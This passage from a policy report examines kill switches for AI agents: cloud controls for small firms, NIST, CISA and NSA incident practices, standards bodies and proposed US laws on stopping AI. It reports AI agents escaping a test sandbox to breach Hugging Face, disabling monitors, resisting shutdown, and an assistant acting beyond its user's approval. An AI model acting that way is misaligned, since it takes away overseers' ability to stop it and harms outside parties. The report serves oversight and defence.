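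Agents that restrain one another also belong in a group. IMDA gives the example of a support agent that offers refunds to settle complaints quickly, while a revenue-protection agent blocks refunds above a threshold. If staff stopped only the revenue-protection agent, the support agent would lose its limit. The retailer could make the switch pause both agents, or enforce the threshold at the gateway, where it would still apply if either agent stopped.

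Combined authority can also come from running several copies of the same agent. If the retailer runs ten copies of its refund agent and each may pay out $15,000 a day, together they may pay out $150,000. The limit should apply to the total paid out by all ten.

### Firms that cannot build a control plane

A shop with five employees is unlikely to build a control plane, but its cloud platform may already provide much of one. According to IT Brew, a business can use its cloud platform's existing controls to give each agent an identity, as DigiCert advises. On AWS Bedrock, Amazon's platform for building AI applications, those controls can also limit what each agent can access and revoke that access if necessary. Cloud services also offer credentials that expire after a set time.

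These controls provide an identity, revocable credentials and a basic manual stop. Large cloud platforms generally also keep access logs and send billing alerts, although an alert that only sends an email does not limit spending. The shop has to name the owner and decide which refunds count as wrong, because the cloud platform cannot determine either.

Cloud controls may also fail to cut off access to services outside the platform. If the payment company issued the key that the refund agent uses, removing the agent's cloud identity may leave that key valid. The shop needs a one-page list of every outside service the agent can use, with instructions for cancelling its access to each. Two people should practise using the list, in case one is on holiday when the agent goes wrong.

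Many small firms will buy an agent that a provider runs for them. OpenAI says such a provider is responsible for protecting any credentials it stores, and the customer for limiting the access it grants. IMDA suggests asking vendors for keys with limited permissions, a separate identity for each agent and logs of what the agent does. If a vendor cannot supply these, IMDA advises considering another product or giving the agent a smaller job.

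Giving the agent a smaller job is often the right choice for a small firm. Suppose the shop's payment company offers only one kind of key, which allows refunds of any size. The shop could withhold the key from the agent and have it draft refunds for an employee to send. If checking a refund takes a minute and staff time costs $30 an hour, each check costs 50 cents, or about $1,800 a year at ten refunds a day. A switch that cost $25,000 a year would be cheaper than manual checks only above about 137 refunds a day.

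The comparison assumes that employees actually check the agent's proposals. IMDA recommends recording how often people reject or change them and how quickly they respond.

If the shop cannot meet the target time, it should also narrow the agent's authority. For example, if nobody can stop the refund agent overnight, the shop can limit the agent's credentials to opening hours. A firm with 20 supplier invoices a month probably does not need a payment agent, since ordinary accounting software can schedule payments that the owner has approved. IMDA notes that fixed workflows suit some tasks better than agents do, and the Australian Cyber Security Centre suggests that organisations consider dropping low-value processes.

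Narrow permissions also help against agents that belong to other people. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) recounts a news report about an AI assistant that booked gym classes for its user further ahead than the rules allowed. It also removed another customer from a waiting list without its user's approval, and could not undo the removal. The gym had no switch for a customer's assistant, but a booking system that prevented customers from changing each other's places on the list would probably have stopped the removal.

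## Which standards bodies and industry groups could write a common standard

The retailer on its own set the target times for its four agents, and neither its bank nor its payment company has agreed to meet them. A common standard would hold all three companies to the same deadlines and tests. Government scientists, international committees, internet engineers and software vendors could each write part of one, and several have started.

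### NIST's programme for agents

NIST, part of the US Department of Commerce, develops measurements, test methods and voluntary guidance. It does not regulate companies, but regulators and standards committees often borrow its work. In February 2026 it launched an initiative on standards for agents. *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation* describes three lines of work: helping industry write standards while promoting US leadership in international bodies, supporting open-source protocols (agreed formats for messages between programs), and researching agents' security and identity.

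NIST expects industry to write the standards. NIST's *AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026) describes the agency's own role as holding technical meetings, looking for gaps and producing voluntary guidelines. The launch announcement covers security and interoperability (the ability of different companies' software to work together), but it does not mention stopping an agent. The law firm Pillsbury (2026) expected the work to cover security controls, permissions and testing, any of which could include a kill switch. It adds that NIST's voluntary guidance often influences what regulators expect and what large customers require of suppliers. A shop could therefore end up following NIST guidance because its bank requires it.

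In September 2026 an executive order told US federal agencies to write "super intelligence", or SI, in place of "artificial intelligence". NIST's centre for AI standards, CAISI, became CAISSI, and its documents now call an ordinary AI agent an "SI agent". Committees in other countries are unlikely to adopt "SI", so anyone who borrows NIST's text for an international standard will have to replace the term.

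### Ten practices for laboratories

On 16 October, CAISSI, the National Security Agency (NSA) and CISA published ten voluntary practices for handling incidents that occur while companies train and test powerful agents. *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (Johnson, 2026) calls the document the government's most detailed guidance on securing the sandboxes in which models are tested.

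NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) advises developers to decide in advance how they will respond to particular scenarios and to build software that enforces those decisions automatically. It also advises that they be able to "rapidly block, contain, or terminate agent activity". According to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, incident response should include automatically shutting down the affected runs, pausing similar agents and revoking any credentials the agent reached. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* reports that developers should also have a shutdown policy for when a monitor fails or is tampered with, which would give them a reason to stop an agent that disabled its monitor.

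The advice on restarting is the most useful part for a kill-switch standard. National Law Review reports that developers should rebuild from verified copies and confirm that monitors, logs, network restrictions and shutdown mechanisms work before an agent resumes. They should also check that the strengthened controls would have caught the incident, for example by replaying it. The shop could replay its refund agent's incident by sending the same customer messages to a copy that pays only test accounts. If the copy still issues the bad refunds, the agent isn't ready to return.

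The practices are weaker on triggers and speed. They recommend clear criteria and a severity score for incidents, but the agencies list severity scores as an area for future work, so each developer has to create its own. The practices also use the word "rapidly" without setting a time limit.

The agencies' definition of an incident could also cause trouble if someone copied it into a kill-switch standard. A "control incident" is one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that break the operator's limits, such as unauthorised payments. NIST, NSA and CISA treat payments caused by an attacker's hidden instructions as instructed, so such an attack is not primarily a control incident. Suppose the refund agent pays the same customer eight times. It may have misread the refund policy, or the customer may have hidden an instruction in a message. Investigators need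 to know which, but a warehouse clerk who sees the payments can't tell and should stop the refunds either way. A kill-switch standard therefore needs triggers that work in both cases.

The practices are mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents on long tasks with little supervision, although the agencies say they may also apply to companies that deploy such agents. Advice to preserve model weights makes sense for a laboratory but is of little use to a shop that rents its model. The May guidance from CISA and its foreign partners suits the shop better. TechInformed expects that guidance to make buyers' security, legal and procurement teams tougher on products with broad default permissions or poor audit records.

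Ariel Parnes of Mitiga argues in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* (2026) that the October practices leave organisations exposed when agents harm them. The agencies recommend a channel for reports from outsiders, and they want developers to notify anyone whose systems an agent compromised, but a victim can only report the problem and wait. In July, Hugging Face could defend its own servers but had no means of stopping OpenAI's agents. A standard could require developers to pause suspected agents within a set time of receiving a credible report, while staff investigate. It would also have to deal with false reports, which a competitor could use to interrupt a rival's business.

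Lawyers at Epstein Becker Green predict in the National Law Review that the practices will become the benchmark for whether a company designed and deployed its AI reasonably. This is plausible for AI laboratories, which now have few excuses for lacking a tested shutdown. It seems less likely for the shop, at least until someone writes a version for ordinary businesses.

### Revocable identities

NIST's identity work applies more directly to an operator's switch. In *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems*, Booth (2026) and colleagues at NIST and the research organisation MITRE set out ten principles. Under these principles, as Biometric Update reports them, every agent should have its own identity that can be traced to whoever launched it, and its access should be minimal, temporary and revocable. Separate software should decide what the agent is permitted to do and keep a record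 that the agent cannot alter. If companies followed these principles, a payment company could refuse requests from a shop's refund agent and keep serving the shop's other software.

NIST acknowledges that current standards and products do not fully meet every principle, according to Biometric Update. The OpenID Foundation (2026), which writes standards for online identity, told NIST that people expect detailed results from an identity layer that is "still maturing in its use and deployment". Ryan Galluzzo, who leads NIST's identity programme, told a conference that standards are normally "in a much more mature place" when his colleagues start this kind of project. They had received about 650 replies to their first paper, most with dozens of pages attached. Biometric Update reports that respondents disagreed about whether to adapt or replace existing standards, and that more favoured adapting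 them.

Adapting existing protocols would probably be quicker, because many companies already use them. Hogan Lovells lists several that NIST is considering, including OAuth and the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which connects agents to tools. The first version of NIST's project does not aim to manage agents from untrusted outside sources, so it would help a retailer revoke its own agents' access but would do less for a gym whose customer sends an AI assistant to book classes.

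NIST plans to run demonstrations in business and consumer settings, and then publish a practice guide with working examples built in its laboratory from commercial products. That guide could be much more useful to an engineer than another list of principles.

### A roadmap without deadlines

NIST describes its plans for incidents involving AI in Internal Report 8621, which summarises a workshop held on 14 May. Raunak and Cihon (2026), two NIST officials, trace the work to the White House's AI Action Plan, which told NIST to help include AI in the standards, procedures and equipment that incident-response teams use.

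ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* reports the workshop's finding that isolating one machine may not contain an agent that can reach many connected services. It lists credential revocation, and containment based on what an agent is authorised to do, as areas that need more attention. According to MeriTalk, workshop participants also warned that agent failures may develop faster than people can respond, and wanted clear responsibilities across vendors.

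NIST intends to revise SP 800-61, its main guide to incident response. MeriTalk reports that NIST is considering a Part A on cybersecurity incidents involving AI and a possible Part B on misuse, malfunctions and other unintended actions. If a refund agent misapplied the refund policy by mistake, the incident would belong in Part B, the less certain of the two. If NIST writes both parts, it would make sense to put the requirements for stopping an agent in one place, because the operator will use the same switch for an attack and a malfunction.

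Task Group 8 of NIST's AI consortium deals with agents' capabilities, monitoring and containment. The roadmap describes plans to convene the group, but ExecutiveGov reports that its members had already commented on the October practices. It is meant for organisations that develop and evaluate highly capable agents on long tasks. These organisations know a great deal about agents that escape from sandboxes, but perhaps less about reconciling 200 refunds after an agent is stopped. NIST also plans a wider community on incident management, where retailers and payment companies could raise such problems.

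The roadmap sets no deadlines, but NIST (2026) is taking comments until 18 December on a related draft that classifies attacks on agents and ways to reduce them. The draft could help testers decide what an attacker might try during a shutdown drill.

| NIST's work | Questions it helps to answer | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| Agent standards initiative | None directly | Further guidelines |
| October practices | What is cut off, what state is left, how to test | Work on severity scores |
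| Identity principles | What is cut off | Demonstrations, then a practice guide |
| Incident roadmap | What triggers a stop, who is responsible | Revision of SP 800-61, with no deadline |
| Draft classification of attacks | How to test | Comments close on 18 December 2026 |

### The international committees

SC 42, the joint ISO and IEC subcommittee on AI, is responsible for the controllability specification and its definition of a safe state. ISO reviews technical specifications within three years of publication, so by 2027 SC 42 will have to consider whether to keep this one, revise it, withdraw it or turn it into a full international standard. SC 42 has also worked on ISO/IEC 42105, which gives guidance on human oversight of AI.

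National standards institutes vote on SC 42's texts, which gives the results wide acceptance. But an ISO standard usually takes about three years, and agents have changed a great deal in less time. A limit on how many seconds an agent may take to stop might be out of date by the time the committee published it. Definitions last longer, and if SC 42 defined when an agent counts as stopped, other bodies would not have to write their own definitions.

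The European standards organisations CEN and CENELEC have a joint committee, JTC 21, that is writing standards to support the AI Act. One of its drafts, prEN 18229-1, covers human oversight, logging and transparency. If the European Commission accepts such a standard and publishes a reference to it in the EU's official journal, the law presumes that a company following the standard meets the requirements it covers. Standards from the other candidates would not create this presumption in the EU.

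JTC 21 could therefore fill in much of what Article 14 leaves open, such as how a supplier proves that its stop button puts the system in a safe state. In practice it has until 2 December 2027, when the duties begin for the first group of high-risk systems. It missed its original target of 2025, and the European Commission gave the lack of standards as a reason for postponing the duties. A shop whose refund agent falls outside those duties could still benefit if its vendor also sells credit-scoring software, because the vendor might build one stop mechanism for both products.

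In 2024, IEEE, a professional association of engineers, published IEEE 7009, a standard on the fail-safe design of autonomous systems. The project's stated scope included procedures for measuring, testing and certifying how well a system fails safely, which is close to what buyers of kill switches lack. However, IEEE began the project in 2017, long before businesses gave payment keys to language models. A version for software agents would have to test what the agent does when it fails, whether its access tokens still work, and whether its jobs are still waiting in other companies' queues.

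### A common stop message

A company with agents from three vendors may need three different commands to stop them. With a common stop message, one control plane could stop all three, and a payment company would recognise the message whichever product sent it.

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's protocols, added a standard request to OAuth in 2013 that asks the issuer of a credential, called a token, to cancel it. The program that holds the token is meant to send this request, for example when a user logs out of an app. But a kill switch has to work when that program is a misbehaving agent. The operator can often cancel the token through the issuer's control panel instead, but every issuer's panel is different.

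The OpenID Foundation is closer to having a common revocation message. Its Continuous Access Evaluation Profile defines a notice that one service can send to tell others it has revoked a session. If the shop's identity system sent this notice to the payment company, the payment company could refuse the agent at once instead of waiting 15 minutes for a token to expire. Both companies would have to support the profile. The payment company would still decide how to respond and how fast, though a kill-switch standard could set a deadline.

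The Linux Foundation, a non-profit for open-source projects, hosts MCP and Agent2Agent, a protocol that agents use to pass tasks to one another. Both protocols have messages for cancelling work in progress, but the receiving program may be unable to comply, perhaps because it has already finished the task, and the cancellation doesn't revoke any credentials. These messages are therefore useful for an orderly stop, in which a harness tells a cooperative sub-agent to abandon a task. To stop a sub-agent that ignores the message, the operator still has to block its access.

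Agent2Agent could help with the jobs that outlast an agent if its cancellation message also reported what the sub-agent had already done. If staff learned that a sub-agent had sent 12 refunds before stopping, they would know which payments to check. They would still need to compare that report with the payment company's records, because the sub-agent might be wrong.

Anyone can submit a draft to the IETF, so a proposed agent protocol with a promising title may have no support from the companies that would need to adopt it.

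### Control lists and vendors

OWASP and the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, write lists of security controls. OWASP relies heavily on volunteers and can publish quickly. Drafts of its AI Security Verification Standard have included a check for a manual kill switch that halts the model immediately. An auditor can use this check to find companies with no switch, but the check sets no time limit, and neither does the Secure Controls Framework's entry.

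The Cloud Security Alliance publishes an AI Controls Matrix and runs a public registry where cloud companies post assessments of their own security. If the registry also listed how long each company took to start refusing an agent after its access was revoked, customers could compare them. The companies would first have to measure this the same way, and the many alliance members that sell cloud services might resist a comparison that embarrassed them.

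Vendors could create a common standard without a committee if enough of them copied one product's stop command. A good command could spread as fast as the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which was adopted in roughly this way. Anthropic released MCP in November 2024, OpenAI and Google announced support within about six months, and Anthropic handed it to a new foundation under the Linux Foundation in December 2025.

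Companies have less incentive to adopt a shared stop command than they had to adopt MCP, which made every company's agents more useful by connecting them to more tools. A shared stop command would make it easier for customers to move between vendors such as CrowdStrike and JetStream, so the market leader would have little reason to offer one. Large customers could change this by refusing to buy kill switches that work with only one vendor's agents.

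A standard written only by vendors would also need an outside test, because each vendor might time a shutdown by what its own product does. A company whose product works at the gateway might measure the time until the gateway blocks the agent, while one that revokes access rights might measure the time until the issuer marks them invalid. A shop whose agent issues refunds cares about when the payment system refuses the next refund, which could be later than either.

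### How the candidates compare

The ratings below are rough judgements about what each candidate could contribute, and they assume that it would choose to take on the work.

| Candidate | Speed | Technical detail | Reach | Independence from vendors | Part it could supply |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIST | Months for advice, longer for laboratory guides | Low in principles, high in laboratory guides | Mainly US, but widely borrowed | High, though AI companies advise it | Test methods and measured stop times |
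| ISO/IEC SC 42 | About three years | Medium | Worldwide | Fairly high | Definitions, including the safe state |
| CEN-CENELEC JTC 21 | Slow and already late | Medium | EU, with legal effect | Fairly high | Proof of compliance with Article 14 |
| IEEE | Several years | High | Worldwide, voluntary | Mixed | A certificate for failing safely |
| IETF and OpenID Foundation | A year or more | Very high | Wherever software adopts the protocol | Mixed | Revocation messages |
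| Linux Foundation | Months | Very high | Users of its protocols | Low to mixed | Messages that cancel tasks |
| OWASP and Cloud Security Alliance | Months | Low to medium | Auditors and security teams | High for OWASP, mixed for the alliance | Checklists and public records |
| Vendors | Fastest | High, but often private | Their own customers | None | Working products |

The groups closest to vendors tend to move fastest, while the committees with the most authority are slow. Waiting for a single group to write the whole standard would probably be a mistake. For example, the OpenID Foundation's revocation notice already exists, and companies could start using it for agents while SC 42 is still discussing how to define "stopped".

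NIST seems best placed to start on the missing numbers because its laboratory will already have commercial identity products connected for the practice guide. Staff could revoke a test agent's credentials and record how long each connected system continued to accept them. Without such measurements, a standards committee would have to rely on vendors' claims. If most systems refused the agent within 20 seconds and a few took 15 minutes, the committee could see that a 30-second limit was achievable and ask the slow companies what they would have to change.

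The tests should include agents that cooperate with the stop and agents instructed to resist it. NIST, NSA and CISA already advise developers to attack their own controls using both people and AI systems, as long as an AI attacker could not harm critical systems, and a kill-switch test could do the same. The results would depend on how capable the attacking model was, so NIST would need to repeat the tests that use one as models improved.

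A single deadline is unlikely to suit every industry. As with machinery, a general standard could leave room for more specific ones, with separate deadlines for payments, software and physical equipment. Payments may be the easiest place to start, because the card networks already require shops and payment companies by contract to follow a security standard, PCI DSS. A similar contract term could require a payment company to refuse a revoked agent within 25 seconds, even if the company had no contract with the agent's vendor. That term would cover refunds to cards, but the retailer's $400,000 a day in bank transfers to suppliers would need a separate agreement among banks.

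## Which lawmakers and regulators could require a common standard

A law can set a stop deadline for companies that have no contract with one another, such as the retailer's bank and the provider whose model runs the retailer's agents. Between July and September 2026, members of the US Congress proposed three laws on stopping AI, each aimed at different companies.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act in the US House of Representatives on 23 July. The bill covers an AI system that meets three conditions. The computing power used to develop it would cost more than $100 million at US cloud prices, the company offers it to others through a hosted service or something similar, and the company and its affiliates earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year.

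The retailer with four agents sells about $131 million of goods a year and earns nothing from selling AI, so the Act would not apply to it or to most other companies that run agents. It might apply to a large software company that sells agents built on someone else's model, because the definition includes systems that incorporate a covered system. The Department of Homeland Security would update the definitions every year, which would be necessary because as computing gets cheaper, a model that costs $100 million to develop today will eventually fall below the threshold.

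A covered company would have to maintain the ability to do four things:

- Stop inference, which means stop running the model to produce output.
- End users' access to the system.
- Suspend an account, a user or a pattern of use that the company or the department considers risky.
- Shut the system down.

The third ability is the most useful to other businesses, since a provider could use it to stop one customer's rogue agent while still serving everyone else. The bill does not define how shutting down a system differs from stopping inference, so a provider might not know whether it must also cancel credentials or end jobs the system has started.

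The department would also have to consider requiring graduated measures, matched to how severe and immediate the risk is. The mildest is throttling, which means slowing the model, limiting users' access or reducing its computing power. The others are restricting one of the model's capabilities, suspending it, shutting it down, and moving operations that depend on it to a backup or an earlier version. The Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (2026) says developers would have to be able to throttle their systems, but the bill only requires the department to consider making them do so.

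CISA, part of the department, would have 180 days after the bill becomes law to publish voluntary standards for shutting down covered systems. These could become the first official specification for a provider's switch. But the compulsory rules are due within 90 days, so companies would have to build the switch before they had the standards for it. It would make more sense to reverse the deadlines, or at least to let the first rules refer to a draft of the standards.

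The bill is clearest about who may order a stop. The Secretary of Homeland Security could do so, after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, if a "covered incident" has occurred. These include sabotaging a shutdown instruction, hiding from a monitor, and unintended conduct that kills at least ten people or causes $100 million in damage. The company would have to preserve the model's weights and records, notify users where practicable, and confirm that it had carried out the order, all "as soon as practicable". That deadline is no more precise than the Secure Controls Framework's "immediately".

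A company could face fines of up to $2 million a day for breaking the rules and up to $20 million a day for violating the emergency provisions. At the higher rate, a company just at the revenue threshold would owe a year's revenue from the system after 25 days. But a technical defect does not count as a violation if the company fixes it within 30 days of discovering it. The bill does not itself require drills, so a company might discover a defect only when an emergency shutdown failed, then avoid a fine by fixing it within 30 days. A rule requiring a successful test every quarter would close most of this gap.

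### Whether it would have covered the July incident

Lieu's office says the bill "addresses the problems caused by these two recent incidents", meaning OpenAI's breach of Hugging Face and the suspension of Anthropic's models. The bill's text gives reasons to doubt that it does so for either incident.

The bill covers an incident only if it happens "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing", and OpenAI's agents were taking a test when they escaped. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill Into House* (2026) also reports that the bill covers systems offered to third parties, whereas the breach involved a model OpenAI had not released.

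A lawyer could argue that the bill would still cover the incident, because it defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment and Hugging Face's servers were not part of one. But the bill does not define "other structured testing", so OpenAI could reply that its agents were still being tested when they were on those servers.

The timing may explain the poor fit. Virtualization & Cloud Review's *Just Before Hugging Face Breach, 'AI Kill Switch' Bill Was Introduced* notes that the posted draft is dated 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, and OpenAI identified its models as the cause on 21 July. The sponsors probably wrote the exclusion before they knew of the case they later cited in support of the bill.

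Congress has good reason to exclude tests. Laboratories provoke models into resisting shutdown to study the behaviour, and they might run fewer of these tests if they had to tell the government each time a model resisted. Congress could keep the exclusion but end it as soon as a system affects computers outside the test environment. It would also need to state explicitly that the bill covers unreleased models.

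The claim about Anthropic's models has a different weakness. The government suspended them in June because of what they could do, but the bill allows an emergency order only once an incident "has occurred". To suspend a model for its capabilities alone, the government would probably have to use export law again.

The FRONTIER Act, a broader bill on the most advanced models, goes further on both points. According to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), it would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model's development, deployment or internal use if it "presents an imminent catastrophic risk". Such an order could apply to a model still inside the laboratory and could be issued before any harm occurs. But "catastrophic" is a high bar, and the Hugging Face breach may not have met it.

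### Standards for companies that run agents

The Stop Rogue AI Act deals with the operator's switch. Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, introduced it on 9 September, according to Gottheimer's office (*Gottheimer Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Stop Rogue AI Agents*, 2026), though ITPro gives the date as 15 September. Others expected it on 3 September, but the Congressional Record (2026) for that day does not list it under either sponsor's name.

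The bill would have NIST write standards for finding every agent on an organisation's systems, verifying who built and runs it, monitoring it, and revoking its access "at any time". According to Axios' *New bill cracks down on AI agents after Hugging Face breach*, the standards would also cover tamper-proof logs, and NIST would have a year to write them. The standards would be voluntary for most organisations, but companies bidding for new federal contracts would be expected to comply.

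This is closer to what the refund shop needs than anything in the AI Kill Switch Act. An inventory would show the shop which agents it has, and revocation would cut off the right one. The sponsors' summary does not mention how quickly a revocation must take effect or what should happen to refunds already in a queue, but NIST could address both.

The bill's supporters include Palo Alto Networks, which sells security software, and Infoblox, which sells services based on the internet's domain name system. Infoblox praises the bill for favouring open discovery standards built on that same system. That approach may be technically sound, but NIST should test it against other methods.

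### An emergency button for every advanced model

Senator John Kennedy, a Republican, has proposed a simpler bill, the AI Emergency Button Act. It would require any advanced AI model sold in the United States to have a kill switch, and the model's developer would decide when to use it. Kennedy argues that people must be able to shut down a system that becomes uncontrollable, particularly if AI begins to improve itself, Anews reports. He admits the bill is imperfect but thinks Congress will otherwise do nothing, according to The New York Sun's *Rand Paul Spikes Kennedy’s Bill To Mandate AI ‘Kill Switches’*.

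On 16 September Kennedy asked the Senate to pass the bill by unanimous consent, a shortcut that a single senator can block. Rand Paul, another Republican, objected that an open-ended mandate could cover software throughout the economy, including search engines and medical programs. "Are doctors going to have to build a kill switch into drug prescription analysis?" he asked. Paul proposed a bipartisan committee to study the risks, but Kennedy rejected the idea as another delay.

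Paul's objection is strong against a law that leaves "advanced" vague, because a developer of a prescription checker would not know whether the law applied or what kind of switch would satisfy it. The AI Kill Switch Act largely avoids this problem with its two thresholds. But narrowing the mandate does not reduce the number of companies that a shutdown could affect. If the prescription checker runs on a covered model, shutting down that model disables the checker too, even though its developer has no legal duty to build a switch.

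Kennedy would leave the decision to stop a model with its developer, which knows the system best. But the developer loses revenue when it stops a popular model. In June, OpenAI's staff saw an alert and let the test run continue, and a law that required only a kill switch would not have changed that decision.

### Where the bills stand

None of the bills has become law. Any that the president has not signed when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them.

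| Bill | Whom it would bind | What it would do about stopping AI | Status at the start of December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917) | Providers of the largest models | Require four shutdown abilities; allow emergency orders | In the House Homeland Security Committee |
| Stop Rogue AI Act | Federal agencies and contractors; voluntary for others | Have NIST write standards for controlling agents | Introduced, not enacted |
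| AI Emergency Button Act, Senate | Sellers of advanced models | Require a kill switch | Fast-track attempt blocked on 16 September |
| AI Emergency Button Act, House | Developers of advanced models | Require a kill switch | Introduced by Tom Kean Jr on 24 September, not enacted |
| FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | Developers of the most advanced models | Allow emergency orders from the Commerce Department | A sponsor is rewriting it |
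| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Developers of advanced AI | Require authorisation; allow orders to disable systems | In committee |

Lieu wants Congress to pass his bill before January. If it does not, he will be better placed to pass it in the next Congress, because House Democrats elected him to their fourth-highest post on 18 November. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats will have at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. Moran will help lead a new cross-party group on AI safety, which already has more than two dozen members.

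Those majorities may not be enough, because President Trump might veto a mandate. Axios reports that US officials pressed other large economies in September to take a hands-off approach to regulating AI. If every member voted, Democrats would need about 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate to override a veto. The Stop Rogue AI Act may have better prospects than the other bills, because it requires little of companies that do not sell to the government.

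### California's panel

States could act sooner. In September 2026, California Governor Gavin Newsom issued an order providing for an expert panel to advise the state on emergency shutoffs.

California came close to requiring a shutdown switch in 2024, when its legislature passed SB 1047. The bill would have required developers of the most expensive models to be able to carry out a "full shutdown" promptly. Governor Newsom vetoed it, objecting that it singled out models by their size and cost, regardless of whether they were used in high-risk settings. The same objection applies to the AI Kill Switch Act, whose $100 million threshold is similar to the one in SB 1047.

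The panel could respond to Newsom's objection by basing duties on what an agent can do, as DataRobot's tiers do, regardless of how much its model cost to train. It could also recommend a time limit for payment systems to start refusing a stopped agent, which none of the federal bills includes. Newsom leaves office in January, so his successor will decide what to do with any advice that arrives after that.

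Federal law could limit what California does. Broadband Breakfast reports that the FRONTIER Act, as introduced, would bar states from placing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. A duty to maintain a switch does not obviously fall under any of these, but a duty to have it audited might. Lori Trahan, one of the bill's sponsors, now proposes to override only state laws weaker than the federal one. The strictest state's deadline could then become the practical standard for a company that runs agents in several states.

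### Financial supervisors

Regulators can already inspect the systems of banks and payment companies. Most of the relevant rules cover technology in general, so they also apply to AI agents.

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied to financial companies since January 2025, is the nearest of these to a kill-switch rule. It requires companies to design their network connections so that they can instantly cut or isolate them to stop a problem from spreading. Companies also need a plan for leaving any technology supplier that supports a critical function. A bank that could not disconnect a misbehaving agent, or could not operate without it, would have trouble meeting these duties.

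British regulators require each large bank or insurer to identify its important business services and set the longest tolerable disruption to each. Since March 2025, these firms have had to be able to stay within those limits in severe but plausible circumstances. If a bank sets a two-hour limit for payments and an agent processes them, the bank has to be able to stop the agent and move the work to people or another system within two hours. The limit applies to restoring the service, so a bank could meet it and still take 20 minutes to stop an agent that was losing money.

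FINRA, which oversees US brokers, discussed agents in its December 2025 annual oversight report. It suggested that firms consider monitoring what agents can access, keeping people involved, recording agents' actions and restricting their behaviour. In November 2025, the Monetary Authority of Singapore proposed guidelines on AI risk that also cover agents. Neither sets a common time limit for stopping agents, comparable to the five-second limit for alerts in European trading rules.

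Supervisors could add such a limit more easily than most legislatures could, and they have authority over the companies that decide when a revoked key stops working. Every shop that used those companies would benefit without doing anything. The limit would not help a shop notice bad refunds sooner, or protect customer records that an agent had already copied from a database.

### Singapore and China

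The EU's AI Act will impose a binding duty on high-risk systems. Singapore and China illustrate two other approaches.

Singapore has chosen voluntary guidance. IMDA's framework for agents advises companies to plan how they will take a malfunctioning agent offline and limit the damage it can do. A company that ignores the advice commits no offence, but it remains responsible for what its agents do. Voluntary guidance suits a technology that changes quickly, because IMDA can revise the framework without new legislation and has already added case studies such as Dayos. But a payment company that finds revocation expensive does not have to speed it up.

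China's interim measures for generative AI have been binding since August 2023. A provider that discovers illegal content must promptly stop generating and transmitting it, remove it and correct the model. If someone uses the service for illegal activity, the provider must take measures such as warning the user, limiting functions, or suspending or terminating service. These steps resemble the graduated measures in the AI Kill Switch Act.

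The trigger is much narrower than a company would want for its own agents. A refund agent that pays the same customer eight times has produced no illegal content, so that duty would not require anyone to stop it. The measures also apply only to services offered to the public in mainland China, so they could cover a shop's customer chatbot but not an internal finance agent that pays suppliers.

### What a provider-level shutdown would do to a business

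If a government orders a provider to stop a model, the businesses that use it may have done nothing wrong and may get no warning. Under the AI Kill Switch Act, the provider would have to tell users about an order where practicable, but would not have to tell them in advance. The provider would have 48 hours to ask the department to reconsider, and might wait up to five more days for an answer. The bill gives the provider's customers no such right. The order would remain in force during the review, so a business should plan for at least a week without the model.

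Gartner's *The U.S. Kill Switch Act Demands Vendor-Agnostic Agentic AI* warns that even a partial restriction, such as a provider slowing a model or removing one of its tools, can make a business process fail. If an order halved the refund agent's capacity from 300 refunds a day to 150, staff who can handle ten an hour would need 15 extra hours a day to process the rest. If the order disabled only the model's ability to run commands, the retailer's coding agent would stop working but its search assistant would keep working.

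Based on the earlier estimates, losing all four agents would cost the retailer about $445 an hour. An outage as long as Fable 5's would include 12 full working days and cost almost $43,000, before any late-payment fees. If the retailer expected one such outage every two years, it could justify spending about $21,000 a year on an alternative that replaced all the lost work.

Gartner advises companies to put their own software between their agents and the provider, so that they can switch to another provider's model or to an open-source one on their own servers. It considers disruption highly probable. A bill that has not left committee is weak evidence for that, but the government suspended Fable 5 without the bill, so the risk exists whether or not it passes. Darren Guccione of Keeper Security told ITPro that a business should first list the processes that depend on AI, the provider behind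 each, and the data and systems connected to them. Gary Barlet of Illumio advises against depending on a single provider where possible.

Switching models takes more than changing an address in a settings file. A second model given the same instructions may approve different refunds, and a monitor tuned to the first model's behavior may raise false alarms about the second. The retailer should run the standby on a sample of real requests every month and compare its decisions with the main model's. The standby should also come from a different company, because an order could cover everything one provider offers.

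Automatically switching an agent to a backup model can defeat a kill switch. Suppose the provider suspends the retailer's account because the coding agent has started attacking another company. If the retailer's software treats this as an ordinary outage and connects the agent to a second model, the attack may continue. The software should leave an agent stopped until someone knows why the first model became unavailable. The search assistant could be an exception, since it can only read, but a person should approve the change of model for any agent that moves money or alters systems.

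Ordering a provider to shut down its model would not stop an open-source model running on the retailer's own servers. Rep. Ted Lieu told reporters that his bill, as written, would not affect models whose weights anyone can download, according to an article on his office's website. But the retailer would have no provider to stop the model in an emergency, so it would need a working switch of its own.

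Gartner also expects customers and insurers to ask what a business would do if its provider were shut down. A shop with five employees could reasonably answer that it has a refund form and two people who know how to use the payment system. A company that sells AI services to hospitals would need a tested second model.

### Four routes to adoption

Governments could get companies to adopt a common standard through purchasing rules, licences, liability or a direct mandate.

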